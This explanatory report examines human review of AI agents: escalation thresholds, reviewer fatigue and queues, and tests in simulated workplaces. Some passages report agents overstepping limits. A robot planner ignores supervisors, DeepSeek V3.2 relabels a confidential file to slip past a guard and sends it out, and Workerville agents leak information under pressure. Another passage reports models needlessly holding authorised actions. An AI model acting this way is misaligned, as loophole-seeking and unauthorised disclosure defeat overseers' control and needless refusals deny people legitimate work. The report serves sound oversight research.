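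### Choosing and testing an arrangement

In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, published READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a framework that builds on selective prediction. An organisation can use it to find the cheapest arrangement that meets a reliability target, and then test whether that arrangement actually meets it.

The organisation first defines success, runs the agent on representative cases, and records the confidence signal and whether each result was right. It then tries the available thresholds on one part of these cases and picks the cheapest that meets the target. The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review multiplied by the share of cases reviewed, so if all reviews cost the same, the cheapest threshold is the one that sends the fewest cases to review. The decision to accept or review comes after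 the agent has finished, so the organisation can test every threshold on the same saved runs.

It then freezes the threshold and applies it to the remaining cases, which weren't used to choose it. The arrangement qualifies only if a 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability, not just the estimate, meets the target. If the arrangement fails, the organisation can't adjust the threshold and retest it on the same cases.

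Freezing the threshold is important because the one that does best on one set of cases has usually benefited from some luck. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by adding five percentage points to the target when they choose the threshold, so 76% becomes 81%. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the arrangements qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

The study used audits of hospital records. In one kind of case, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard, answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives its confidence as a percentage. Sixteen systems each audited the same 750 cases. The study used half of the cases to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them.

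Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of verdicts right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. Meeting a 76% accuracy target required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was the better guide to its mistakes. In comparisons of a right verdict with a wrong one, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the right verdict about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). Across the 16 systems, this measure had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a buyer who knows only a system's accuracy cannot predict how much review it will need.

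| System | Right without review | Cases reviewed for a 76% target | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Cases reviewed if reviewers get 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 68.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% (fails) | 37.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

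For Sonnet 5, 264 of the 375 unseen cases passed the threshold, and the agent was right in 221 of them, or 83.7%, with a lower bound of about 79.5%. The other 111 cases go to reviewers, whose success rate Chatrath and colleagues put at 90%. The lower bound for the agent and reviewers together is therefore 0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90% = 82.6%, well above 76%.

Sonnet 5's result is so far above the target that 29.6% probably overstates the review it needed. The threshold chosen for a lower target of 71% sent only 12% of its cases to review, and its lower bound on the unseen cases was 78.3%, which would also have met the original target. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and switching to that threshold afterwards would defeat the purpose of freezing the choice. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 doesn't depend on the target, however. To reach an estimated 80% on the unseen cases, Sonnet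 5 needed 12.0% review and GPT-5.4 needed 29.3%.

GLM-5.2 was the only system that failed to qualify, although it was among the most accurate. Its threshold let through 89% of cases, and its estimate of 76.2% was too close to the target to be convincing with only 375 cases. Even perfect reviewers would not have made it qualify, because they would have seen so few cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, so it had few possible thresholds, and none below full review met the target with the margin. It therefore qualified only with people doing all the work.

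Chatrath and colleagues also tested a rule that sends every "indeterminate" verdict to a person, whatever the stated confidence, and applies a confidence threshold only to the rest. It needed slightly less review on average than applying a threshold to every verdict (48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time because "indeterminate" is sometimes the right answer. The rule reduced review because the systems' indeterminate verdicts were right only about half the time. An organisation should therefore test simple rules based on the type of result before it relies on stated confidence.

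### The assumed reviewer

The weakest part of the study is the 90% figure for reviewers, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They applied it to every arrangement, although they acknowledge that a stricter selection may leave reviewers with harder cases.

If reviewers instead get 80% right and the organisation chooses new thresholds accordingly, people must review 41.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 68.8% of GPT-5.4's. Nine of the 16 systems have to send every case to a person. The average share of cases reviewed, across all systems and targets, rises from 53.0% to 76.3%.

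The five-point margin accounts for part of this jump. It raises a 76% target to 81% at the selection stage, which is more than reviewers achieve even if they see every case. A system can reach 81% only if the results it handles alone are better than the reviewers' work, and most of the systems had no threshold that selected such results. The same happens with better reviewers at higher targets. With reviewers at 90%, the margin raises an 85% target to 90%, and every system then sends more than 90% of its cases to review. A smaller margin would reduce the review burden but lead to more failures on unseen cases.

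The effect is different if the organisation has already chosen its thresholds and then finds that its reviewers are less accurate than it thought. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still qualify if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time. GPT-5.4's needs at least 80.5%, so it would narrowly fail at 80%. Chatrath and colleagues report this break-even accuracy for each arrangement. It may be the most useful result for a hospital, which could use planted tests to check whether its own reviewers reach it.

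A system can even qualify because its reviewers are assumed to be weaker. GLM-5.2 failed when assumed reviewer performance was 90% but passed at 80%, because the lower figure required a stricter threshold and far more review. A "qualified" label alone is therefore a poor basis for comparing systems, and buyers also need the escalation rate and the assumed reviewer performance.

The amount of review also depends on the definition of success. Under a stricter definition, a correct verdict doesn't count if the agent made a disqualifying error in reaching it. About 22% of all runs contained such an error, and average review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. For the 76% target, Sonnet 5 then needed 41.6% and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, so the gap between them narrowed. (Chatrath and colleagues write that neither can be deployed under this definition, but their own table shows both qualifying.)

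Neither definition separates safety from useful completion, and like Completion under Policy, both count a minor failure the same as a serious one. Under the framework, an organisation can add a limit on severe errors, such as a maximum probability of a specified event or a maximum average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The clinical study didn't use such a limit. Applying one would require many more cases, since 375 cases contain few of the worst outcomes.

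### Why rare dangers swamp reviewers

The systems in the clinical study got between a quarter and a third of their verdicts wrong, so a reviewer would regularly find something to correct. Dangerous actions by an agent are usually much rarer, so a reviewer would find them less often.

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. An automated reviewer catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and it flags 89 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable actions. A person who works through the 1,088 alerts will find that only about 8% are real. In general, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, d the share of those that the checker catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

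p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The 89% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent that blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for that test, so the 1% is only an illustration.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-alarm rates for an earlier version of the system. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. A slower model then re-examined the flagged actions, cutting the rate to 0.4%. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the filter's alerts would be real, compared with about 17% after both stages. However, adding the second stage also meant missing more dangerous actions. On a set of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authorisation,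 the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate for the full system could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a single positive result have it. In cyber defence, the share of alerts that are real can be far smaller. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, so analysts there would have to open around 10,000 alerts to find one.

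When dangerous actions are this rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of alerts much more than catching extra dangerous actions does. In the example with 100,000 actions, if the checker caught all 100 dangerous ones, only 9% of its alerts would be correct. If it still missed 11 but its false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, 47% would be correct. But those 11 actions would never reach a reviewer, so better reviewers could not stop them. An organisation that tunes its checker only to reduce false alarms may miss more dangerous actions.

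A checker can still be worth using when few of its alerts are real. At three minutes each, reviewing 1,088 alerts takes about 54 hours, while reviewing all 100,000 actions would take 5,000. If the reviewers recognise every real danger, they spend about 37 minutes per danger, which is worthwhile if it prevents the deletion of a production database. Anthropic reduces the burden further by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The main effect of a false alarm is then that the agent has to try again, although the user loses the chance to notice a pattern in the early blocks.

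### Waiting for a reviewer

These calculations assume that somebody is free to look at each case as it arrives. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, instead treats escalations as a queue. In a queue, a modest increase in the escalation rate can cause a very large increase in delay. For example, a reviewer who averages three minutes a case can handle 20 cases an hour. In the standard queueing model, if cases arrive at random at an average of 16 an hour, the average wait before review is about 12 minutes. At 19 an hour the average wait is 57 minutes, and at 20 or more the queue grows without limit.

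*SARC* compares the wait for review with the time in which the action can still be easily undone. If the wait is longer, the review comes too late, and the organisation has to add reviewers, escalate fewer cases or prohibit that type of action. This comparison makes the AI Act's requirement for "effective" oversight more concrete, because an auditor can measure waiting times. Like IMDA's guidance, *SARC* calls for denial by default when no reviewer is available in time, but this is safe only when not acting does no harm. For example, a patient whose prescription renewal is stuck in a queue may be worse off than one who gets a slightly imperfect renewal.

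AI assistance can lengthen the queue even when it shortens the average task. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that checks AI drafts and later repairs the errors it missed. Most tasks become quicker, but a few take very long and delay everything behind them. In an invented example, one person receives five tasks an hour, each taking exactly ten minutes, and the average wait is 25 minutes. With AI, 95% of the tasks take three minutes and 5% take two hours. The average task takes under nine minutes, but the average wait rises to nearly two hours. A report of "time saved per task" could therefore be accurate even though customers wait more than four times as long. In the paper's model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if the review time plus the expected repair time is less than the time to do the task by hand.

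Time pressure is also likely to affect review quality. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which also models escalation and congestion, assumes that reviewers are always right and suggests fatigue as a topic for future work. If reviewers' accuracy fell as the backlog grew, escalating too much would cause mistakes as well as delay.

### Reviewers who tire

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) calculates how a human reviewer's fatigue could affect the approval of a coding agent's actions. An automated reviewer gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and one person reviews the rest.

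Turan first assumes that the human reviewer never makes a mistake. The penalty is 50 points for letting through an action that the agent should never take, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for interrupting the person unnecessarily. With these penalties, asking the person is worthwhile whenever an action has more than a 2% chance of being in the most serious category. The automated reviewer could seldom be sure that the chance was 2% or lower for the difficult actions in the test, so escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

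In the next step, the person's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, and reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review. It reaches 50% at the 50th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

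Dangerous actions can get through because the software never escalated them or because a tired person approved them. When the software escalates more actions, it misses fewer dangerous ones, but the person has more chances to miss one. Turan simulated the process with 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous, at a range of thresholds.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Missed-danger rate at the best escalation rate | Missed-danger rate if everything is escalated |
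|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through if the reviewer sees everything, but only about 35 do at the best escalation rate. This is because every review past the reviewer's capacity makes later reviews less reliable. If 20 dangerous actions are still to come while reliability is falling, one unnecessary escalation lets through another 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 of them on average. Escalating almost everything, which was best with a perfect reviewer, is now worse than escalating about two-thirds.

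This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from observing people, as Turan acknowledges. Turan simulated the reviewers and chose a formula in which reliability falls steeply with workload, without fitting it to any data. One person labelled all 125 actions, and when a language model labelled them in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance), agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is too generous. In Anthropic's test, paid testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

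The mix of actions limits the result even more. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's set are dangerous because the set deliberately favours hard cases, so 64% is not a recommended escalation rate for an agent whose actions are nearly all harmless. The model also leaves out useful completion, since it doesn't count good actions that a tired person rejects or tasks that stall while waiting for approval.

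Applied to the earlier example of rare dangers, Turan's formula suggests that adding reviewers or breaks can stop more dangers than reducing false alarms. Suppose one person with a capacity of 25 reviews all 1,088 alerts in one sitting, with the 89 real dangers spread evenly among them. The person's average reliability is about 23%, so they stop only about 21 of the 89. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 189 alerts and raise the number stopped to about 35. If the organisation instead kept the original checker and divided the alerts into 44 sittings of at most 25, each with a fresh reviewer, the formula implies that all 89 would be stopped. Escalating less is the best response only when the organisation can't add reviewers or give them breaks. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a reviewer recovers completely between sittings.

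Zhang and colleagues use a more detailed fatigue curve, in which a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks and then declines. Their gate counts the cases the person has already handled and learns when to stop sending more. They tested it on four sets of images, including photographs and slides of colon tissue, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed this kind of curve. On one set of photographs, the experts started at 70–90% accuracy, peaked at 80–100% and could eventually fall to 40–50%. The gate was more accurate than four earlier methods that treat human accuracy as constant, whatever share of the images the AI handled. The simulated experts tired by design, which should help a method that allows for fatigue, but the gate was also the most accurate in a variant where the experts stayed above 80%.

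Such a gate may conflict with a governance requirement. Late in a shift, it can leave a difficult case to the AI because the person is too tired to do better, even though it would have sent the same case to a person earlier in the shift. That may improve average accuracy, but it would breach a rule that a person must check every case of that kind. An organisation under such a rule would have to limit shift lengths or slow the system down instead.

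Either way, it needs to know how quickly its reviewers tire. It could find out by planting errors at known points in a shift and comparing the catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 62 planted errors early in the shift and 62 late in it. A large review team could collect that many over a few weeks, but a single reviewer who saw one planted error a day would need about four months.

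## Tests of AI agents in simulated workplaces

The models above require error rates, which researchers can measure inexpensively in a simulated workplace. They build a sandbox with invented records and working software tools, then give an AI agent a task and a set of written rules. When the agent finishes, a program usually compares the final state of the sandbox with an answer key. Because the task stays the same, researchers can change one thing, such as the wording of a rule, and measure the effect.

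A test that checks only the final state can miss unauthorised actions. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated kitchen robot that has to move a mug from the counter to the dining table. Another object hides the mug, and the robot may not open the cabinet without a supervisor's approval. One robot opens the cabinet anyway, gets the mug and finishes the task. Another asks first, gets approval 1.2 seconds later and then finishes. The mug ends up in the same place both times, so the checking program also has to read the log, which shows that one of the first robot's four actions was unauthorised. Approval can arrive so quickly because the supervisor in such tests is also software.

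### What governance cost in a simulated household

Qin and colleagues ran four systems through 125 household scenarios, 25 for each of five types: restricted actions, conditions that change mid-task (such as a failing sensor), faults such as a missed grasp, software upgrades that change permissions, and a supervisor who steps in to stop the robot or change its task. The first system was a planner that chose whatever was most likely to finish the task. Two others imitated published robot designs: SayCan, which factors in whether the robot can perform an action, and Code as Policies, in which a language model writes the control code. The fourth, the governed system, was the first planner with an added layer that checked permissions, detected changes and kept a log.

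The governance score runs from 0 to 1 and averages four parts: keeping to permissions, recovering from faults, coping with upgrades, and accountability.

| System | Governance score | Tasks finished | Finished when a supervisor stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governed planner | 0.944 | 69.6% | 52% |
| SayCan-style planner | 0.723 | 89.6% | 100% |
| Code-writing planner | 0.636 | 88.0% | 92% |
| Task-only planner | 0.577 | 89.6% | 100% |

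Measured by useful completion, the governed planner probably did better than the task-only planner, although it finished 87 tasks and the task-only planner finished 112, a gap of 20 percentage points. Of the 25 tasks in that gap, 12 come from the scenarios in which a supervisor stepped in. The task-only planner ignored the supervisor every time and finished all 25 tasks in those scenarios. The test counted them as successes, but they are not useful completions. Without them, the task-only and SayCan-style planners each have 87, the same as the governed planner's total. Some of the task-only planner's 87 broke other rules, since about a third of its actions in the restricted-action scenarios were unauthorised.

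The governed planner may still have stopped too often, because some supervisors only changed the task's constraints and a better system might have adapted and finished. The planner also lost five tasks to upgrades, four to restricted actions, three to changed conditions and one to faults. Some of these losses were unavoidable, because about a fifth of the scenarios were dilemmas with no fully compliant answer. In one type of dilemma, a safety policy forbade using the stove while another allowed it.

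The governance score deserves less weight than the completion figures. Qin and colleagues wrote the policy tables, derived the answer key from them, and built the governed planner with a component for nearly everything the test measures. The other systems kept no log of permission decisions, so they automatically scored zero on that item. All four systems scored at least 0.997 on recovering from faults, so that part doesn't distinguish between them. The paper also gives the code-writing planner's rate of detecting changed conditions as 40% in one place and 88% in another. The systems ranked the same under three weightings of the score's parts, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real homes.

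*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by largely the same group, reports 1,000 simulated trials of a governance layer that checks a robot's actions beforehand and monitors them as they run. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but rival methods that only checked beforehand did equally well. When conditions changed during an action, monitoring reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. These results suggest that robots need monitoring as well as prior approval, because approval cannot account for changes that occur after an action begins.

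### Six ways to state and enforce one rule

Abdullah X's experiment with a confidential file, mentioned earlier, compared six arrangements in 384 runs each. An agent working for one organisation could use an internal specialist or a more attractive one outside. The agent was allowed to send the file outside only with approval or after an authorised removal of sensitive content. To tempt the agent, Abdullah X cut the reward for the internal route in steps from 10 to 2, while keeping the reward at 10 for the outside route and 9 for the outside route with approval.

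Three arrangements used only written instructions: a short rule, a detailed rule explaining that summarising or relabelling the file does not lift the restriction, and the detailed rule together with the file's original permission. Two used a software guard. One guard checked the file's current label, and the other checked its original permission and any authorised changes. The remaining arrangement had no rule.

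| Arrangement | Runs with a violation attempt | Runs with a realised violation | Useful completions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46* | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) | 6 |
| Short rule | 27* | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) | 8 |
| Detailed rule | 0 | 0 | 365 (95.1%) | 19 |
| Detailed rule and original permission | 7* | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) | 18 |
| Guard checking the current label | 46 | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) | 4 |
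| Guard checking the original permission | 51 | 0 | 367 (95.6%) | 17 |

*Inferred from the realised violations, because these arrangements had nothing to block an attempt.

Safety and useful completion mostly improved together, largely because a run that ends in a violation cannot count as useful. The three arrangements with the fewest violations had a small drawback, shown in the last column: they left 17 to 19 runs with neither a violation nor a useful completion, compared with 4 to 8 for the others. Fewer violations justify that drawback when the task involves a confidential file, but they might not when it is a restaurant booking.

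With no rule, the violation rate rose with temptation, from 0% when the internal route brought the best return to 20.8% when it brought the worst. A company that tests its agent only on tasks where the permitted route is also the easy one will therefore underestimate the violation rate.

All 22 violations under the label-checking guard happened in scenarios where Abdullah X had built in a loophole that let an ordinary step, such as relabelling the file, change its label to "allowed". In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 identified that the policy blocked the outside route, then relabelled the file and sent it. Nothing in its instructions suggested looking for a loophole. DeepSeek used the loophole in 18 of its 24 runs in these scenarios and Mistral Small 4 used it in 4, while the Gemini and GPT models never did. In a smaller follow-up on the hardest cases, the label-checking guard let through violations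 in 25% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more expensive model. The detailed rule and the guard that checked the original permission had no violations, and the agents finished every task.

The loophole was deliberate, so these rates are weak evidence of how often real guards fail. They do show that a guard's reliability depends on the accuracy of the record it checks. They don't show that written rules work better than software, because agents under the detailed rule were told that relabelling did not lift the restriction, while those under the weaker guard were told that it checked the current label. An organisation could also combine the detailed rule with the stronger guard, but the experiment did not test this. None of the outcome measures counts requests for approval, so the safest arrangements may have needed more human review than the table suggests.

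A separate experiment in the same paper found that revealing a limit can change agents' behaviour. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and none could get more than 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise their own payoff, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 when the agents could see the cap. When agents were told to maximise everyone's welfare, these requests rose from 2 to 16. Adding a sentence that told agents to request only what they needed reduced both counts to zero. The effect is small, but it is relevant to any policy that tells an agent the exact amount above which a person will check its work.

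### When longer instructions help

*When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tested giving agents a complete operating manual on CHI-Bench, a set of 75 healthcare administration tasks. The tasks are split equally between prior authorisation, in which a clinic seeks an insurer's approval for treatment; utilisation management, in which the insurer decides whether care is justified; and care management, which involves contacting and supporting patients. The simulator has 20 applications, 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. An agent passes a task only if every required check succeeds.

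Johnson and Naimi first added a general procedure of about 5,200 characters to the agents' instructions. On prior authorisation, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 6 passes out of 25 to 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each rose from 3 to 8. GPT-5.6-sol stayed at 7. In utilisation management, Gemini's average score fell by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit.

A smaller model, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, passed 2 of 20 tasks without the procedure and 1 with it. A single sentence telling it to re-read every record to confirm that its changes had been saved raised this to 4. These numbers are tiny, but the instruction plausibly helped, because the weaker models often moved on after making a change without checking that it had been saved.

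Johnson and Naimi's explanation is that a model needs spare capacity to keep track of the procedure while doing the task, and that weaker models lack it. In support of this, Qwen averaged 0.478 with the procedure cut to about 1,200 characters, 0.431 with no procedure and 0.393 with the full version. But Johnson and Naimi inferred spare capacity from the models' type and results instead of measuring it separately. Spare capacity also can't be enough for a model to benefit, since GPT-5.6-sol is a frontier model and gained almost nothing from the procedure.

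They then gave Opus 4.8 a definition of "done" for each task, listing what the finished work had to contain. The definitions were based on the case's records and policy and on published standards, not on the answer key. One important correction was to use the billing and diagnosis codes in the patient's chart even where a textbook would suggest different ones.

| Area | No procedure | General procedure | Task-specific definition of "done" |
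|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 24% | 40% | 68% |
| Utilisation management | 8% | 16% | 39% |
| Care management | 40% | 56% | 40% |

(The care-management figures are only roughly comparable, because the simulated patients ran on different models and the first figure comes from a public leaderboard.)

The rise from 40% to 68% on prior authorisation is the study's most striking result and the most vulnerable to overfitting. Johnson and Naimi had refined the task-specific facts after seeing which of the same 25 tasks failed. They later froze the instructions and ran what they call a held-out test, but it reused those tasks. Without the task-specific facts but with the rest of the added advice, the pass rate was 48%, so 20 of the 28 points gained over the general procedure depended on those facts. Adding the facts turned seven failures into passes and two passes into failures, and chance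 alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

Johnson and Naimi conclude that most of the improvement should carry over to other cases, because 48% is double the 24% that Opus achieved without a procedure. This conclusion is reasonable for the general advice, but much less so for the task-specific facts. Before relying on the method, a hospital should test it on new cases and count the time needed to write and check a definition for each one.

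The procedure's instruction to "drive the case to its correct terminal status" also created a problem. In some cases, a software tool recommended submitting a request that the agent should have held back, and one model followed the tool every time, even when told it could override it. Johnson and Naimi then rewrote the paragraph so that denying, not submitting, gathering more information and escalating all counted as complete outcomes. With this change, the task that had been hardest to fix went from a complete failure to a complete pass. One task is weak evidence, but the change is easy to make, and other organisations may well have instructions that treat stopping as failure.

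### Pressure from supervisors, peers and memory

Agents at work also deal with impatient users, exchange messages with other agents and keep notes from earlier jobs. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varied these influences while keeping 210 workplace tasks unchanged. A simulated supervisor could encourage caution, stay neutral or press the agent to act before getting approval. Simulated peers could warn against shortcuts or recommend them. The agent's memory could contain reminders to be careful, or resentment and precedents for acting first. Testing six models under 16 combinations of these influences took about 20,000 runs.

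When every influence was neutral, agents disclosed information without authority, took a destructive action or did deficient work in 26.7% of runs. The rate of unauthorised disclosure was 16.5% with no adverse influence, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third adverse influence adds little pressure and may conflict with the others, but they did not test this.

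Pressure from a supervisor to act affected some models much more than others. It raised GPT-5.2's overall failure rate from 30.0% to 74.8%, but raised that of Tencent's HY-3 only from 12.9% to 21.4%. Good influences did not reliably offset bad ones. When an agent already had harmful memories, adding a supportive supervisor and cautious peers increased the overall failure rate by 14.5 percentage points. Nobody has a good explanation for this increase, which occurred in all six models.

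The supervisor in these tests is also the user whose task the agent is doing. In the adverse condition, that user may ask the agent to skip an approval or disclose restricted material, so part of the increase comes from the agent obeying its user. Whether that is the agent's failure depends on who has the authority to waive the rule. Either way, relying on an agent to resist its own user is a weak safeguard, and a technical limit on what the agent can send would be safer. The overall failure rate also combines poor work with dangerous acts, so a company repeating the test should report them separately. Luo and colleagues checked the model-based judges' decisions against human labels.

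### Holding back authorised work

An agent can also fail by stopping when it should continue. This was the more common error in the test by Serdar and Mertayak, where models wrongly held 28.1% of acceptable actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones. The models read a description of each proposed action and the evidence for it, then decided whether to proceed or hold, without a working sandbox. The 30 test conditions were models run with different amounts of reasoning. Each condition judged every scenario five times, and the rates count the majority verdict.

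Many of the needless holds came from scenarios that resembled a known scandal, although the evidence had cleared the risk. In one scenario, a benefits agency is about to send 12,400 debt notices using a method that its own legal review found unlawful. Models held the notices in all 30 conditions. In the matching scenario, the agency wants to send a single notice, and signed checks confirm its legal basis, the recipient's records and due process. Models held this notice in 24 of the 30 conditions. They also held a credit-limit increase in all 30 conditions, although it had passed signed fairness checks. Overall, models were right in 98.5% of cases based on public scandals and in 63.8% of the matching cases where the evidence had cleared the risk.

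This gap may be due more to the answer key than to the models, since it shrank from about 35 points to about 4 under the human raters' majority labels. The instructions may also have contributed. Models were told to ask a person when an action was materially risky, for example because it was external, sensitive or costly, and a debt notice is arguably all three. The models may therefore often have been about as cautious as a careful employee would be. The 28% false-alarm rate is also unlikely to apply to routine work, since models were right in 99.5% of the ordinary control cases.

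The differences between models matter more to a buyer. The rate of needless holds ranged from 10.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, both without reasoning. More reasoning cut GPT-5.4 nano's rate to 44.6% but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 14.3% to 30.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's majority verdict was right in 93.4% of scenarios, but all five of its verdicts were right in only 79.2%. A company should therefore test a model more than once, with the settings it will use.

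Serdar and Mertayak point out that ST-WebAgentBench, the test of agents on business websites described earlier, found the opposite problem, with agents failing to ask permission before critical actions. The two results are compatible because a model in Serdar and Mertayak's test only has to judge one action, while a web agent has to notice, in the middle of its work, that there is a decision to make. A model that judges well when given a single action may still fail to stop and ask during a longer task. This is one argument for a separate automated reviewer whose only job is to check proposed actions.

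### How many cases go to a person

Few of these studies measure how much work reviewers would have. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) is an exception. It tests a rule-based system that allows an agent's action, denies it or sends it to a person. Its 150 scenarios are based on EU and Austrian law, and two annotators labelled them without seeing each other's answers or the system's. The annotators would have allowed 80 actions, denied 50 and sent 20 to a person.

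The system agreed with the two annotators in 120 of 150 cases. In the other 30, it sent an action to review that both annotators would have allowed. It therefore sent 50 cases to a person instead of 20, and its false-alarm rate was 37.5% (30 of the 80 actions they would have allowed). It allowed none of the 70 actions that the annotators would have denied or sent to review, but with only 70 such cases, the true rate of wrongly allowing them could still be about 4%.

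Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose language model, did better on the same cases. It agreed with the annotators on 146, also allowed none of the 70, and sent 24 to review. On these cases, the rule-based system was no better at preventing wrong permissions and needed twice as much review, although Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call this a trade-off between safety and utility. The rule-based system did deny three actions that Gemma only sent to review, which would matter if the reviewer then approved them. Its other advantages are that it gives the same answer to the same inputs and that an auditor can replay its decisions under the rules in force at the time.

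The same paper shows how much the results depend on who wrote the answer key. On a separate set of 60,000 synthetic cases, the rule-based system was right 98.9% of the time and wrongly allowed none. The answer key for those cases encoded the same rules about evidence and review that the system enforces. On the 150 cases labelled by outsiders, accuracy was 80%. The developers' provisional labels had also differed from the outsiders' in 30 cases, and in all 30 the developers chose review where the outsiders would have allowed the case. The system was probably cautious because its developers were.

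Even the human labels may not be fully reliable. The two annotators agreed on all 150 cases, which is rare for such judgements, and Serdar and Mertayak's three raters agreed much less. Either the scenarios were unusually clear or the annotators had very similar backgrounds. Real requests are likely to be less clear.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) reports an escalation rate of 29.2% for a system that keeps a portable record of each action, its approval and its outcome. The design of the test determined this rate, so it does not measure how much review agents need. Wang ran 24 scenario templates in each of four types of software environment, for a total of 96 cases. According to the answer key, the system should allow the action in 24 cases, simulate it first in 20, send it for approval in 28 and block it in 24. The system matched the key in every case, so it sent 28 of the 96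 to a person.

Wang's experiments with parts of the system removed are more informative. When the system lacked information about where data was going and whose account was involved, its escalation rate fell to 16.7%, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 87.5%. It made 12 fewer escalations and 12 new errors, so the lighter review burden almost certainly came from missing cases that needed approval. When the system lacked information about whether an approval could stop the action, escalations rose by 8 and there were 8 errors, which suggests needless reviews. A company that saw only the escalation rate might have preferred the version that missed cases.

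One of the four environments can mostly only record actions after they happen, so a reviewer there could not be relied on to prevent anything. Every template ran in all four environments, so 7 of the 28 approval cases were in that one. Wang, who works for a company called Ond Holdings, withheld the scenarios and exact thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether the labels were sensible. Neither Wang nor Mohsenzadegan and colleagues measured how long a review took or whether a reviewer under normal workload would have decided correctly.

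### How long the scores last

Absolute scores go out of date quickly, so a buyer can't use the results of these studies to choose among current models. Qin and colleagues' household planner used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, Abdullah X's main experiment used inexpensive models such as GPT-4.1 Mini, and Serdar and Mertayak closed their list of models on 8 June 2026.

Tests that rely on simulated people can also go out of date. CHI-Bench used a language model to play the patients in its care-management tasks. The vendor has since retired that model, so new runs fail unless testers substitute another. The simulated patients were also inconsistent, agreeing to take part in one run and refusing in the next. Johnson and Naimi traced one apparent improvement to a patient who happened to agree.

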